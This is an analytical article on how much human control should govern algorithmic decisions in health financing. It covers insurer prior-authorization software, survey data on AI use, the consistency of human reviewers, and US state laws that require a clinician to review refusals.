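# Human control over algorithmic decisions in health financing

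## Health financing decisions and the forms of human control

Public insurers, private insurers and health ministries use algorithms to help decide whom they cover, which treatments they pay for and which bills look wrong. In *Machine learning in health financing*, Mathauer and Oranje (2023), of the World Health Organization's health financing department, ask governments and researchers how much machine-supported decision-making is desirable in this field and how much control people should keep. They leave both questions open, but say that machine learning should support human judgment and not replace it. That principle settles little in practice, because an official who confirms every refusal a computer proposes also satisfies it, at least on paper.

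Health financing means paying for health care collectively, and it has three parts. Revenue raising means collecting the money, for instance through taxes and insurance contributions, and deciding how much each person owes. Pooling means holding that prepaid money in a common fund, so that members who stay well help pay for those who fall ill. Whoever runs the pool also decides which groups get subsidised cover and how to compensate a fund whose members are sicker than average (risk adjustment). Purchasing means spending the pool on care, which involves choosing hospitals and doctors, setting their rates and paying their bills. Decisions about which services a scheme covers, and what share the patient pays, are closely related to purchasing.

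### Eight uses of machine learning

Machine learning is a family of statistical methods that find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases, without a programmer spelling out each step. Mathauer and Oranje list eight uses of it and sort them by financing function. This table adds a last column showing whose case the output decides, because that matters more for human control than the financing function does.

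| Use | Function | What the output decides |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting health spending | Revenue raising, purchasing | Budgets and forecasts; a person's case only if the payer acts on that person's predicted cost |
| Scoring health risks in a pool | Pooling | Transfers between funds; a person's premium or admission where insurers may price by risk |
| Reviewing claims and detecting fraud | Purchasing | A person's case: whether the payer approves a treatment or pays a bill |
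| Designing provider payments | Purchasing | Policy only |
| Monitoring providers' performance and contracts | Purchasing | A hospital's or doctor's case |
| Designing benefits and access conditions | Purchasing | Policy only |
| Identifying people for subsidised cover | Pooling, purchasing | A person's case |
| Enrolling members | Pooling | A person's case |

The examples in the paper show how easily a use can shift from one column entry to another. For revenue raising and budgeting, researchers tested several methods of predicting Swiss patients' costs and finding what raised or lowered them. This could help a planner without determining anything for an individual patient. For pooling, a large private insurer in South Africa collected data on customers' supermarket purchases, gym activity and use of care, and offered lower premiums to those who seemed to live healthily. The insurer was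 also predicting health and cost, but it used the predictions to set what each person paid. Mathauer and Oranje object that such discounts risk fragmenting the pool and may discriminate against the people who most need cover.

In purchasing, one team built models that classified claims to Ghana's public health insurance as legitimate or fraudulent, more accurately and much faster. Another team predicted which health centres' reports most needed checking, using data from a Zambian scheme that pays centres by results. Inspectors would use the Zambian predictions only to decide where to go. The Ghanaian models label individual claims, so a fund that acted on the label alone would leave the decision to refuse payment to the models.

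When algorithms are used to inform policy, people cannot review their use case by case. For example, researchers grouped Portugal's uninsured into three clusters with different needs. There were no individual files to check, but a benefit package based on those clusters could affect every person in them. Human control over such uses has to come from institutional oversight, which uses testing, audit, reporting and outside approval to control whether and how an organisation may use an algorithm.

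### Four kinds of algorithm

These systems fail in different ways, and a reviewer needs different things to catch each kind of failure. Public debate tends to call them all AI.

A rule-matching program applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as approving a scan if the record shows six weeks of physiotherapy. It always gives the same answer for the same record, and anyone who has the rule can check the result. It goes wrong when the rule is bad or when a fact it needs is not in the data it reads.

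Fixed scoring formulas weight the answers to an assessment and add them up. For example, an assessor records how much help a disabled person needs with washing, dressing and eating, and the total score sets a budget or a number of care hours. The calculation is as predictable as a rule, but the individual weights may be hard to defend. If the questionnaire omits a person's needs, that person will score too low even if the assessor fills it in carefully.

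A predictive model learns its weights from past cases and estimates, for example, the chance that a request meets the coverage criteria. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, point out that such models reveal little about what drove a particular approval or denial, which makes the result hard to challenge as unreasonable. They also warn that a model trained on an insurer's past refusals can treat the bad ones as correct and repeat them.

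Generative models produce text. They can read a scanned medical record, summarise it for a reviewer or draft the letter to the patient. Their characteristic error, called a "hallucination", is a fluent statement that the record does not support.

In practice, a single decision may combine these kinds of algorithm. A generative model may extract the words "two weeks of physiotherapy" from a doctor's notes and pass them to a simple rule, which then rejects the request. A reviewer who checks only the rule will find nothing wrong, even if the model misread the notes.

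### One request, five arrangements

Prior authorization is a payer's confirmation, required before treatment, that it will pay. It is part of utilization review, the practice of checking before, during or after treatment whether a service is needed and covered. A refusal is any decision that denies, reduces or ends payment or coverage. In US law, a refusal based on medical necessity is called an "adverse determination". A payer makes a wrongful refusal when it turns down a service that met the coverage rules, and a wrongful approval when it pays for one that did not.

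Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. The coverage rule requires six weeks of physiotherapy first, unless the patient shows signs of nerve damage. This patient has had only two weeks. But the doctor recorded a weak left foot on the fourth page of the scanned notes, and this counts as a sign of nerve damage under the rule, so the request qualifies.

Without a machine, a nurse at the insurer checks the file against the rule. If she reaches page four, she approves the scan. If she is hurried and stops at the physiotherapy record, she passes the file to a physician as a probable refusal, and he might not notice the foot. Because people make this mistake without a machine too, a fair test of a machine has to count their errors as well as the machine's.

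In a "human in the loop" arrangement, software reads the file first and advises, but a person must still act on the case before the decision takes effect. If the software misses the foot and recommends refusal, the nurse can override it (depart from its output), but only if something prompts her to open the notes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The catch rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Mello and colleagues report the concern that even software that only gathers and summarises the evidence, without making a recommendation, can give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer.

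An insurer can also let software approve requests on its own and send the rest to a person. If the software finds the weak foot in the patient's file, the patient gets an answer within seconds and nobody at the insurer reads the file. If it misses the foot, a clinician reviews the case, which arrives marked as not approved by the software. Health plans describe their practice in roughly these terms. Miranda Motter, who represents them, has told state legislators that algorithms can approve up to 80% of prior authorization requests, and that plan medical staff individually review complex cases that may end in refusal. Clinicians would then have more time for each of the remaining requests, if the insurer does not cut their numbers. Nobody at the insurer would notice the software's wrongful approvals, which would be covered by the pooled funds.

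In the next arrangement, called "human on the loop", the software both approves and refuses requests, while a person monitors it and can step in. The refusal letter for the MRI goes out automatically. A supervisor watches refusal rates and reads a sample of files, and after some weeks may notice that the software keeps missing signs of nerve damage in scanned notes. She can then switch it off or have it fixed, which protects later patients. The patient who was refused the MRI benefits only if his file is in the sample or the insurer reviews old cases.

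Finally, the machine may decide every case. The same letter goes out, but a person reviews the file only if the patient or the doctor appeals. The reviewer then has a specific complaint to check, such as an overlooked page, which is a better starting point than a recommendation alone. But patients appeal only a small fraction of refusals, which Mello and colleagues attribute partly to the letters, which many find hard to understand.

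Meaningful human oversight requires a person with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, so including a person in the sequence does not guarantee human control. A nurse who sees only the summary or has one minute per file lacks the information or time for such oversight. Several US states, including Arizona and California, require a clinician's review before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, according to the Kansas legislature's research department in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Such a rule specifies who must review the case but not how much the reviewer must see.

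### What insurers say they do

Most of the public evidence on actual practice comes from one American survey. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate their work, published it in May 2025. Sixteen states collected the answers under their legal powers to examine insurers between November 2024 and January 2025 (NAIC, 2025). They required answers from companies that sold policies in at least one of the sixteen states and had earned more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023, and from others with a large share of a state's market. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 of the 93 companies that responded (84%) used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business.

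That headline figure covers marketing and fraud detection as well as coverage decisions. Among the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 said they were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 29 had such a tool in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to deny requests, and four had it in production. The report's summary states that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations", but that figure includes companies that were only planning or exploring its use, and about 5% had it in production.

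At least four figures from the survey on prior authorization are in circulation, so anyone quoting one should check how it was calculated. The 68% in the summary covers the 52 companies above, including those still exploring use. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives 29% in production, which appears to be 18 of the 62 companies that had any use or plan for it. Mello and colleagues give 37% as "using" it, which matches those 18 plus another 16 that expected to start within a year, out of all 93 companies. The 18 alone make up 19% of the 93. That count is hard to reconcile with the 29 companies that reported a live approval tool for individual policies alone. Respondents probably read the general and the detailed question differently. Between a fifth and two-fifths of companies seems a fair estimate for early 2025.

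Survey counts of AI use depend on how AI is defined. NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024) excluded static scorecards and systems that run solely on preprogrammed rules, but included generalized linear models, a standard form of regression. An insurer whose software refuses requests by a fixed rule, without human review, could therefore truthfully report that it used no AI for denials. The survey also covered only individual, employer and student policies, not Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people.

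The survey asked companies to divide their algorithms among automation (no human intervention), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a person decides) and support (the model provides information without suggesting a decision). Of 84 companies, 54 put their share of full automation at zero, another 27 put it at 5% or less, and two put it at 75%. The low shares may be reassuring, but they count algorithms across all of a company's operations, not the number of decisions each one makes. A single tool that approves most prior authorization requests might be 1% of an insurer's algorithms. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and wondered whether spelling correction in Outlook counted. The answers were also self-reported. A few went beyond general assurances, and one company said its monitoring can include timing staff decisions to detect possible automation bias.

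No later survey by the commissioners appears to have replaced these figures. Deloitte has since surveyed 58 health plan executives, and 97% said that generative and agentic AI could add value in work such as prior authorization, as reported in Becker's Payer Issues' *93% of health plan executives expect AI to ease prior authorization*. These answers mostly reflect what executives hope AI will do. NORC, a US research organisation, concluded that plans now regularly use AI in utilization management, but in varied ways and often with proprietary technology that outsiders cannot inspect. The regulators have meanwhile moved from surveying insurers towards examining them. They would use a draft evaluation tool, described in NAIC minutes from July 2025, to ask insurers how far a human is in the loop for each high-risk model. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry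 balks*, reported plans to try the tool in 2026.

There is no comparable count outside the United States. The literature review behind Mathauer and Oranje's paper found 38 studies. Twenty-two used data from high-income countries, including 12 from the United States, which leaves 16 for all low- and middle-income countries. Many were modelling exercises, and Mathauer and Oranje say that only a few countries' actual uses have been published. A broader search by Ramezani, Takian and colleagues (2023), in *The application of artificial intelligence in health financing*, kept 118 articles from 2000 to 2023, but it covered only English-language publications, and much of what it describes is research tools, such as a simulation for comparing co-payment rules. Mathauer and Oranje cite work from Chile, Estonia and the Philippines on automated claims management in practical use, but they give no figure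 for how many claims in any of those countries are read by a person before the fund declines to pay.

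## The case for automating more

Supporters of automation usually start with how long patients wait for a decision. Mike Tuffin, president of AHIP, the trade association of American health insurers, wants patients to have an answer while they are still with the doctor. He says this will require both insurers and doctors to "eliminate manual processes", according to MedCity News' *Insurers Have Cut Prior Auth by 11% Following Commitments* (2026). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, is also promoting automation. Its rules require many plans to offer an electronic channel for prior authorization from 2027, according to AJMC's *FAQ* (2026). CMS has also begun a trial of AI-assisted review in Medicare.

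These supporters want software to approve requests that plainly meet the rules and to show the remaining staff what to check. Few of them argue that a machine should refuse care.

### Approving the easy requests

Much of the American evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed sum per member to cover Medicare patients. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that these insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. Most such decisions are approvals. In 2018, 95% were, a figure AHIP cited in its own defence in ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). At that rate, if a person reviews every request, about 95 patients in 100 wait for a review that ends in approval. Mello and colleagues conclude that such requests suit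 automation, which would also free medical reviewers for complex cases. Doctors would benefit too. In an American Medical Association survey cited by AJMC, physicians reported completing about 40 requests a week, which took them and their staff roughly 13 hours.

In *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators, the insurer groups AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said that participating plans would issue at least 80% of prior authorization approvals in real time by 2027. The target is a share of approvals, not of all requests, and it covers only requests that doctors submit electronically with all the necessary documents. If a plan receives 100 such requests and approves 95, meeting the target means approving at least 76 in real time. That number would be lower if some of the requests were faxed or incomplete. The National Health Law Program's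 *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that the pledge never clearly defines "real time" and rewards speed over careful individual review.

At least one working system has produced an encouraging result. Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, processes "touchless" requests with a national insurer, with no person involved on either side. Answers come back within an hour, and the company claims a 92% success rate, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. But the figure covers only radiology, and it is unclear whether success means an approval or just an answer.

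A high approval rate is also an argument for dropping the requirement. AHIP says insurers have done some of this, cutting the number of prior authorizations by 11%, or about 6.5 million. Automation could weaken their incentive to go further, because a check that costs the insurer almost nothing is easy to keep, even though the doctor must still supply the documents. Mello and colleagues report fears that cheaper reviews will expand a flawed process. Instant approval is therefore better than dropping the requirement only for services where the check stops or deters enough unjustified requests to be worth the paperwork.

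### How consistent human reviewers are

The case for automation is stronger when algorithms are compared with real reviewers, who disagree a lot. The most careful measurements of this disagreement come from disability insurance, where an expert estimates how much a claimant can still work. Disability insurance pays a cash benefit rather than covering health care, but the expert has a related task, which is to turn medical evidence into a decision about entitlement. Barth, de Boer and colleagues reviewed the research on such judgments in *Inter-rater agreement of disability evaluation* (2017). Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues report in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (2026) that the literature covers 23 studies from 12 countries and shows low to fair reproducibility.

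They also describe an earlier experiment in which 23 psychiatrists assessed one hypothetical claimant with recurrent moderate depression. All of them had the same history, medical reports and video interview. Eight found no impairment, ten found partial impairment and four found that the claimant could not work at all. (The published summary does not account for the last one.)

Studies of real claimants found similar disagreement. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) reports two Swiss studies, with 30 and 40 claimants. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant and three others watched the recording. All four then independently rated the claimant's remaining work capacity from 0 to 100%. Differences between claimants accounted for 43% of the variation in ratings in one study and 44% in the other. The rest came from differences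 between psychiatrists and unexplained noise.

The second study gave the psychiatrists more intensive training, and the share of paired ratings within 25 percentage points of each other rose from 61.6% to 73.6%. More than a quarter of the pairs still differed by more than 25 points, a gap that three-quarters of the psychiatrists in a Swiss survey had said was the most they would accept, or already too much.

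The 2026 analysis also found that judgments of work capacity ranged from 100% down to 5% among ratings with the same overall score for functional limitations. But that score is an average over thirteen abilities, and people with very different problems can have the same average. Some of the spread may therefore be justified, so the disagreement over the same claimant is better evidence.

Software that gives the same answer to the same file would remove this kind of inconsistency, but its answers would not necessarily be right. A model trained on these psychiatrists' ratings would learn something like their average opinion, and there is no independent measure of work capacity to check that average against. Payers can also reduce disagreement without automation. *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*, a further analysis of the Swiss data,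 found higher agreement when the interview covered more work-related topics.

In health coverage, the best evidence on human error comes from a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Coding experts and physicians re-examined refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The sample had 250 refused prior authorization requests and 250 refused payments, and 430 of these 500 cases were eligible for the study. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the prior authorization refusals and 18% of the payment refusals were for services that met the rules. At those rates, the same insurers would wrongly refuse about 85,000 prior authorization requests and 1.5 million payments a year.

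The case for automation depends more on what caused the wrongful refusals than on how many there were. Most of the wrongful payment refusals in the sample came from mistakes in manual review and errors in the claims system. In one case, a reviewer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because it had no prior authorization, although the insurer had granted one and it was in the file. Software that searches the whole file should catch that mistake. Insurers wrongly refused prior authorization for different reasons. They often applied clinical criteria that Medicare's own rules do not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, or demanded documents they did not need. A program that enforced the X-ray rule would make the same wrongful refusals faster and more consistently.

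Automated errors also repeat across claims. One insurer had programmed its system incorrectly, so certain claims skipped the required manual review. The insurer found the fault only when the investigators asked about a single $108 claim, and said it might have affected 163 others. HHS OIG warned that such errors can do more harm than a reviewer's individual mistakes because they continue until someone notices. But one repair to the system fixes all future cases, while correcting a tired reviewer rarely does.

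AHIP complained that press coverage of these findings was misleading, since the investigators objected to just 33 of 247 refusals and insurers approve nearly all requests. The complaint is partly fair, and it implies a higher standard for automation to meet. If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, then roughly 0.65% of all requests are wrongly refused, though the two figures come from different years. A tool that wrongly refused 1% of requests would make more of these errors than the people it replaced. HHS OIG sampled only refusals, so its study gives no estimate of how often reviewers wrongly approved requests.

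More recent data suggest that a patient's chances also depend on the insurer. In June 2024, the refusal rate for admission to a skilled nursing facility ranged from 0.4% to 23% across 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. These insurers must all cover what Medicare covers, but their patients may differ. The investigators said their data could not show which refusals were inappropriate, Healthcare Dive reported. The rates also do not separate decisions made by people from those shaped by software, so they are weak evidence for either.

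### Favouritism and bribery

Some reviewers are unfair on purpose. Mathauer and Oranje argue that machine learning could help where officials have conflicts of interest or can profit from their position, because fewer meetings between people leave less room for arbitrary or discriminatory treatment. They give the example of choosing households for subsidised health cover. An official who decides which families in a village count as poor can favour relatives or ask for money. If a model scores families from existing records instead, the official no longer makes that decision.

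This argument is plausible, but Mathauer and Oranje support it with reasoning rather than a measured fall in bribery. People who enter the household data can still be bribed, and those who set the cut-off score can favour a whole district. Automation probably makes such abuse easier to detect, because an auditor can rerun a formula on the stored data, which isn't possible when a decision was made in conversation.

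### Deciding where to send inspectors

Public insurers in poorer countries may have the most to gain from machine help, because they have little capacity to check claims. Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019) write in *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* that many use simple trigger rules, such as flagging a hospital that reports more patients than it can hold. Mathauer and Oranje expect claims systems that use machine learning to speed up processing, lower staff costs, reduce mistaken payments and lead hospitals to bill more carefully. They add that evidence of the effects on universal coverage is still lacking, and warn that closer monitoring could breed mistrust between hospitals and the insurer.

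Grover and colleagues tried to estimate the savings from better-targeted checks. From 2012 to 2014, Zambia ran a pilot in ten rural districts that paid health centres a bonus for each of several maternal and child health services they delivered. Such schemes give clinics a reason to report more services than they provide, so payers send auditors to compare the clinics' reports with their registers. These visits can be expensive. In Benin, they cost about 30 cents for every dollar of bonus.

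The researchers had both reported and verified figures for 140 clinics in 2013. They labelled a clinic's quarterly report as over-reported if the bonus it implied was at least 10% higher than the bonus on the verified figures. They then trained four kinds of supervised model, which learn from labelled examples, on data from the first quarter and tested them on the rest of the year. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy was about 87% in the first quarter and between 77% and 89% in the later ones. Between 15% and 23% of clinics over-reported in any quarter, so random selection of clinics found an over-reporter only that often.

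The estimated saving follows from a short formula. The net cost of auditing a clinic is the cost of the audit minus the penalty, multiplied by the chance of finding over-reporting. Grover and colleagues used a cost of $1,600 plus a marginal cost of $800, and a penalty of $1,900, the clinic's whole bonus for the quarter:

- Random selection: $2,400 − 0.19 × $1,900 = $2,039
- Random forest: $2,400 − 0.88 × $1,900 = $728

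The audit costs the same in both lines, so the payer's whole saving of $1,311 comes from extra penalties, which are a loss to the clinics that pay them. The formula leaves out other benefits of better targeting, such as deterring false reports and sparing honest clinics a visit.

There are two reasons to doubt the 88% accuracy figure. First, the paper defines accuracy as the share of all clinics that the model classified correctly. Since most clinics were honest, a rule that called every clinic honest would have scored between 77% and 85%. Second, the formula requires a different number, the share of flagged clinics that had really over-reported. That share was about 90% in the first-quarter test, but the paper does not give it for later quarters.

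A more serious problem is that the researchers list the verified figures among the model's inputs, and they had used those same figures to work out which clinics over-reported. A payer choosing where to send auditors does not have the verified figures, because the audit is meant to obtain them. The model's accuracy in real use would almost certainly be lower, but readers cannot tell from the study by how much.

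A much simpler method in the same paper, choosing at random among clinics that had over-reported in the previous quarter, may be more useful. It found another false report 39% to 45% of the time, about twice the rate of ordinary random selection. By the formula above, this would cut the net cost to around $1,600 per clinic. The method needs the previous quarter's audit results but no machine learning, and a clinic can understand why the auditors came. Grover and colleagues' general idea still holds despite these problems, because an auditor checks the registers before anyone loses money, so a wrong prediction about an honest clinic leads only to a wasted trip. They also suggest retraining the model from time to time on a fresh random sample, since clinics may change their behaviour once they know how the payer selects them.

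### "AI never refuses"

Insurers say their own use of AI is similarly harmless because it never makes the final decision against a patient. Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget. The claim is too strong for the whole industry, since a few companies in the NAIC survey were already using AI tools for denials. Software that approves a request within seconds also determines the outcome.

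Stacie Sutter, a vice president at Ensemble, accepts that AI does not issue the denials, but objects that it determines which requests enter what she calls the "denial risk pathway". Software approves the easy requests, and a clinician sees only the rest. Doctors do not know what criteria the software uses, so they can either spend hours adding detail that may not help or accept a higher risk of refusal. Sutter's company works for hospitals and doctors who want to be paid, but it also builds automated approvals with an insurer, so she does not oppose the technology outright.

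Suppose software screens 1,000 requests, of which 950 meet the rules. It correctly approves 760 and routes the other 240 to clinicians. Of these, 190 meet the rules and 50 do not. The share of requests that should be refused is 21% in the clinicians' pile, compared with 5% overall, but nearly four in five of the requests in that pile should still be approved. A clinician who treats the lack of an automatic approval as a warning sign will wrongly refuse some of those 190. Experiments can test whether reviewers rely on such signals.

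The 190 are also unlikely to be a random selection, because software does best with tidy, complete electronic records. Mello and colleagues note that records often omit social circumstances, such as whether a patient has support at home, and that tools may perform worse for historically marginalised patients as a result. Those patients would wait longer and face more scrutiny than others, even if the software never refused them anything.

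In response, the insurers' associations AHIP and BCBSA told regulators, under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals", that a licensed and qualified clinician will review every prior authorization refusal based on medical necessity. BCBSA's *2026 will bring progress on simplifying prior authorization* describes this as a standard already in place. If so, a request that isn't automatically approved gets the same review it would have had without the software, while 760 patients in the example are not exposed to a reviewer's mistakes. This is a good answer as long as the insurer keeps enough reviewers and they judge the remaining files as carefully as before.

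However, the promise covers only refusals for clinical reasons. AHIP says that many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as doctors submitting incorrect information, Healthcare Dive reported. The wording doesn't guarantee that a clinician will review those. Yet some of the wrongful refusals that HHS OIG found in 2019 were of roughly this kind, with the insurer asking for documents already in the file.

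Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, refusal and overturn rates separately for requests that the software sent to clinicians and those it did not. That would help, but the comparison would be hard to interpret, since the software sends clinicians the harder cases. A cleaner test would mix a random sample of requests that the software was ready to approve into the clinicians' pile, without telling the clinicians which they were. If the clinicians refused many of them, either the software was approving too much or the clinicians had come to suspect any request that reached them. The insurer could find out which by having someone else review those files independently.

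## The case for a clinician behind every refusal

Insurers say that a clinician already reviews every medical refusal. Doctors' associations, patient groups and many American legislators want the law to guarantee it. They accept that software may approve a request or find the right page in a record, but they insist that a qualified clinician make each refusal. Six states already had similar laws and seven more passed them in 2026, according to RISE Health's trade summary, *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

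Doctors have led the campaign. The California Medical Association sponsored the state's law, and its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) describes AI as an important tool that should not have the final say. The American Medical Association (AMA) has backed limits too, and its *State Advocacy Update* (2026) calls an Indiana law against automated cuts to doctors' bills "important legislation". In a 2024 AMA survey, 61% of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals, KLRD reports. The survey figure measures doctors' concern, not the number of refusals, and doctors lose income when an insurer declines to pay. But groups that speak for patients reach a similar view. The Medicare Rights Center, which advises people on Medicare, argues that AI is not ready for high-stakes use where nobody monitors it or can check its results.

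### Why refusals need more care than approvals

Supporters often start with the patient's individual circumstances. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025). This is a good argument against a predictive model that compares a patient with an average. Even if most people with a broken hip leave a nursing facility after three weeks, a particular patient may still be unable to climb her own stairs.

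The argument for a clinician is weaker when the software reads the whole record, because the insurer's physician works from the same file and has usually never met the patient either. But the physician can still recognise a good reason that the people who wrote the coverage rule did not foresee, and can ring the treating doctor when the notes are unclear. California and Iowa try to make that conversation possible. California insurers must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. From 2027, a doctor in Iowa can demand a consultation with a suitably qualified reviewer within seven business days.

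Professional accountability is another reason. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* says the state's new law puts medical judgments in the hands of people with the "training, experience, and ethical responsibility" to make them. Unlike software, a physician can lose a licence, but that threat only matters if someone might act on it. An early version of the Arizona bill classed a refusal without individual review as "unprofessional conduct", according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The final law omits this. An older rule still requires the medical director who made the refusal to sign it, which at least tells the patient's doctor who was responsible.

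The most persuasive reason is that wrongly refusing a claim can leave a sick person without treatment, whereas wrongly approving one usually costs the pool some money, spread across all its members. Becker cited figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. Because so few people appeal, a check can help most of those wrongly refused only if it comes before the refusal.

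A rough calculation shows how this justifies reviewing refusals but not approvals. Suppose a clinician's review costs $40 and a wrongful refusal does a patient $2,000 of harm. Suppose also that 13% of the refusals that software proposes are wrong, the share HHS OIG estimated for prior authorization refusals in 2019.

- Reviewing a proposed refusal prevents harm worth 0.13 × $2,000 = $260, multiplied by the catch rate.
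- If 1% of the software's approvals are wrong and each wastes $1,000, reviewing an approval saves at most 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.

Reviewing refusals is then worth the money once clinicians catch about 15% of the errors, while reviewing approvals would not be worth it even if they caught every one. Apart from the 13%, these numbers are invented. Some wrongful approvals also do more than waste money, since an unnecessary operation can injure a patient, so there is a case for having a clinician review approvals as well as refusals of risky or experimental treatments. The calculation also depends on the catch rate, because a physician who signs whatever the software proposes prevents no harm.

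### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

Many of the state laws follow the pattern of federal rules for Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, KLRD explains, a physician or other health professional with expertise appropriate to the service must review medical necessity decisions. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, an insurer making these decisions must consider Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, "physician recommendations, and clinical notes".

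In February 2024 CMS explained how this applies to algorithms. The Heart Rhythm Society's *CMS Releases FAQs on Medicare Advantage Plan Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that insurers may use an algorithm to "assist" in a coverage decision but remain responsible for its compliance with the rules. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, quotes a more specific warning from the FAQs. An algorithm does not comply if it decides coverage from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history", the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. This rules out refusing a hospital admission simply because similar patients usually manage without one, but still allows software to read the patient's notes and recommend a refusal.

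In November 2024 CMS proposed going further by requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. It left the proposal out of the April 2025 final rule but said it might return to the subject.

The regulation's limits on coverage criteria may protect patients more than its clinician requirement does. Plans may not refuse basic benefits using criteria that the regulation does not allow. They can write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them with the supporting evidence. A clinician who faithfully applies an improper criterion, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, does not protect the patient from it.

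Medicaid is the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. According to the eCFR, its private plans must have someone with "appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs make any decision to refuse a service or authorise less than the doctor requested. State insurance laws generally apply to Medicaid plans as well as commercial ones, but not to Medicare Advantage.

### AI may not be the sole basis

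The state laws sound alike in summary but require different things, and the MRI example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the software again misses the patient's weak left foot and drafts a letter refusing the scan for lack of physiotherapy. A physician reads the draft and signs it after ten seconds without opening the notes. An insurer has an obvious reason to tolerate this, since 50 refusals would take a physician twelve and a half hours at fifteen minutes each, but just over eight minutes at ten seconds each.

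The weakest wording forbids insurers only from using AI as the sole ground for a refusal. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* lets software initially review a prior authorization request, but not serve as "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds* reports that the law prohibits insurers from using AI to determine whether to refuse a request. That overstates the ban, since software can supply nearly all the reasoning as long as something else contributes.

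The ten-second signature might pass this test. A regulator could argue that the physician added nothing, so the software's draft was the sole basis for the refusal. The insurer would reply that her agreement with the draft was a second basis. The regulator will struggle to prove otherwise unless she admits that she read nothing else.

Indiana uses similar wording for a different problem, downcoding, in which an insurer changes a doctor's bill to a cheaper service than the one claimed. The patient has already had the treatment, so the immediate loss falls on the doctor. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) bars plans from using an automated process, including AI, as "the sole basis" for downcoding, according to the AMA's summary. Accounts differ on what the insurer must do instead. Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back*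 (2026) describes the missing step as a review of the patient's medical record. The Indiana House Republicans' *Governor ceremonially signs Rep. McGuire's legislation to help Hoosiers with medical debt* calls it "human review". The difference matters for the ten-second signature, because glancing at a bill without checking the patient's record is arguably still human review.

### A clinician must make the decision

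Other laws specify who must decide. Iowa adds such a requirement for requests made from January 2027. If a physician requested the treatment, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty who is trained to treat the condition may refuse it. An eye surgeon, for example, could not refuse a back scan ordered by a neurologist. The reviewer must sign a statement of the specific reasons, and the insurer must attest to the reviewer's qualifications.

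It does much less to control how the reviewer works. Iowa expressly requires reviewers to consider the patient's medical records only on appeal, when a different clinician takes over. A fully qualified neurologist who signed the drafted MRI refusal after ten seconds would still have made the decision, given reasons and supplied a signature.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* requires less. Its sponsor, Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired orthopaedic surgeon, told WSB-TV that a person needs to review the information before an insurer turns down treatment. The bill bars AI from issuing a refusal until a person conducts a review "in which a clinical peer participates". RISE Health summarises this as review and approval by a licensed provider, but the bill does not require the clinician to approve anything. It also forbids AI to "supersede the judgment" of the clinical peer. The bill would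 probably still allow a physician to sign a refusal after ten seconds without forming her own judgment, because she would have participated and the AI would have had no judgment to supersede.

An act that the Texas Legislature passed in 2025 bars companies that review requests from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", but it does not state who must decide instead. The word "partly" is a strong argument against letting a physician sign off on a refusal in ten seconds. If software picks the reason for refusal and writes the letter, and the physician only signs, the software has surely made part of the decision.

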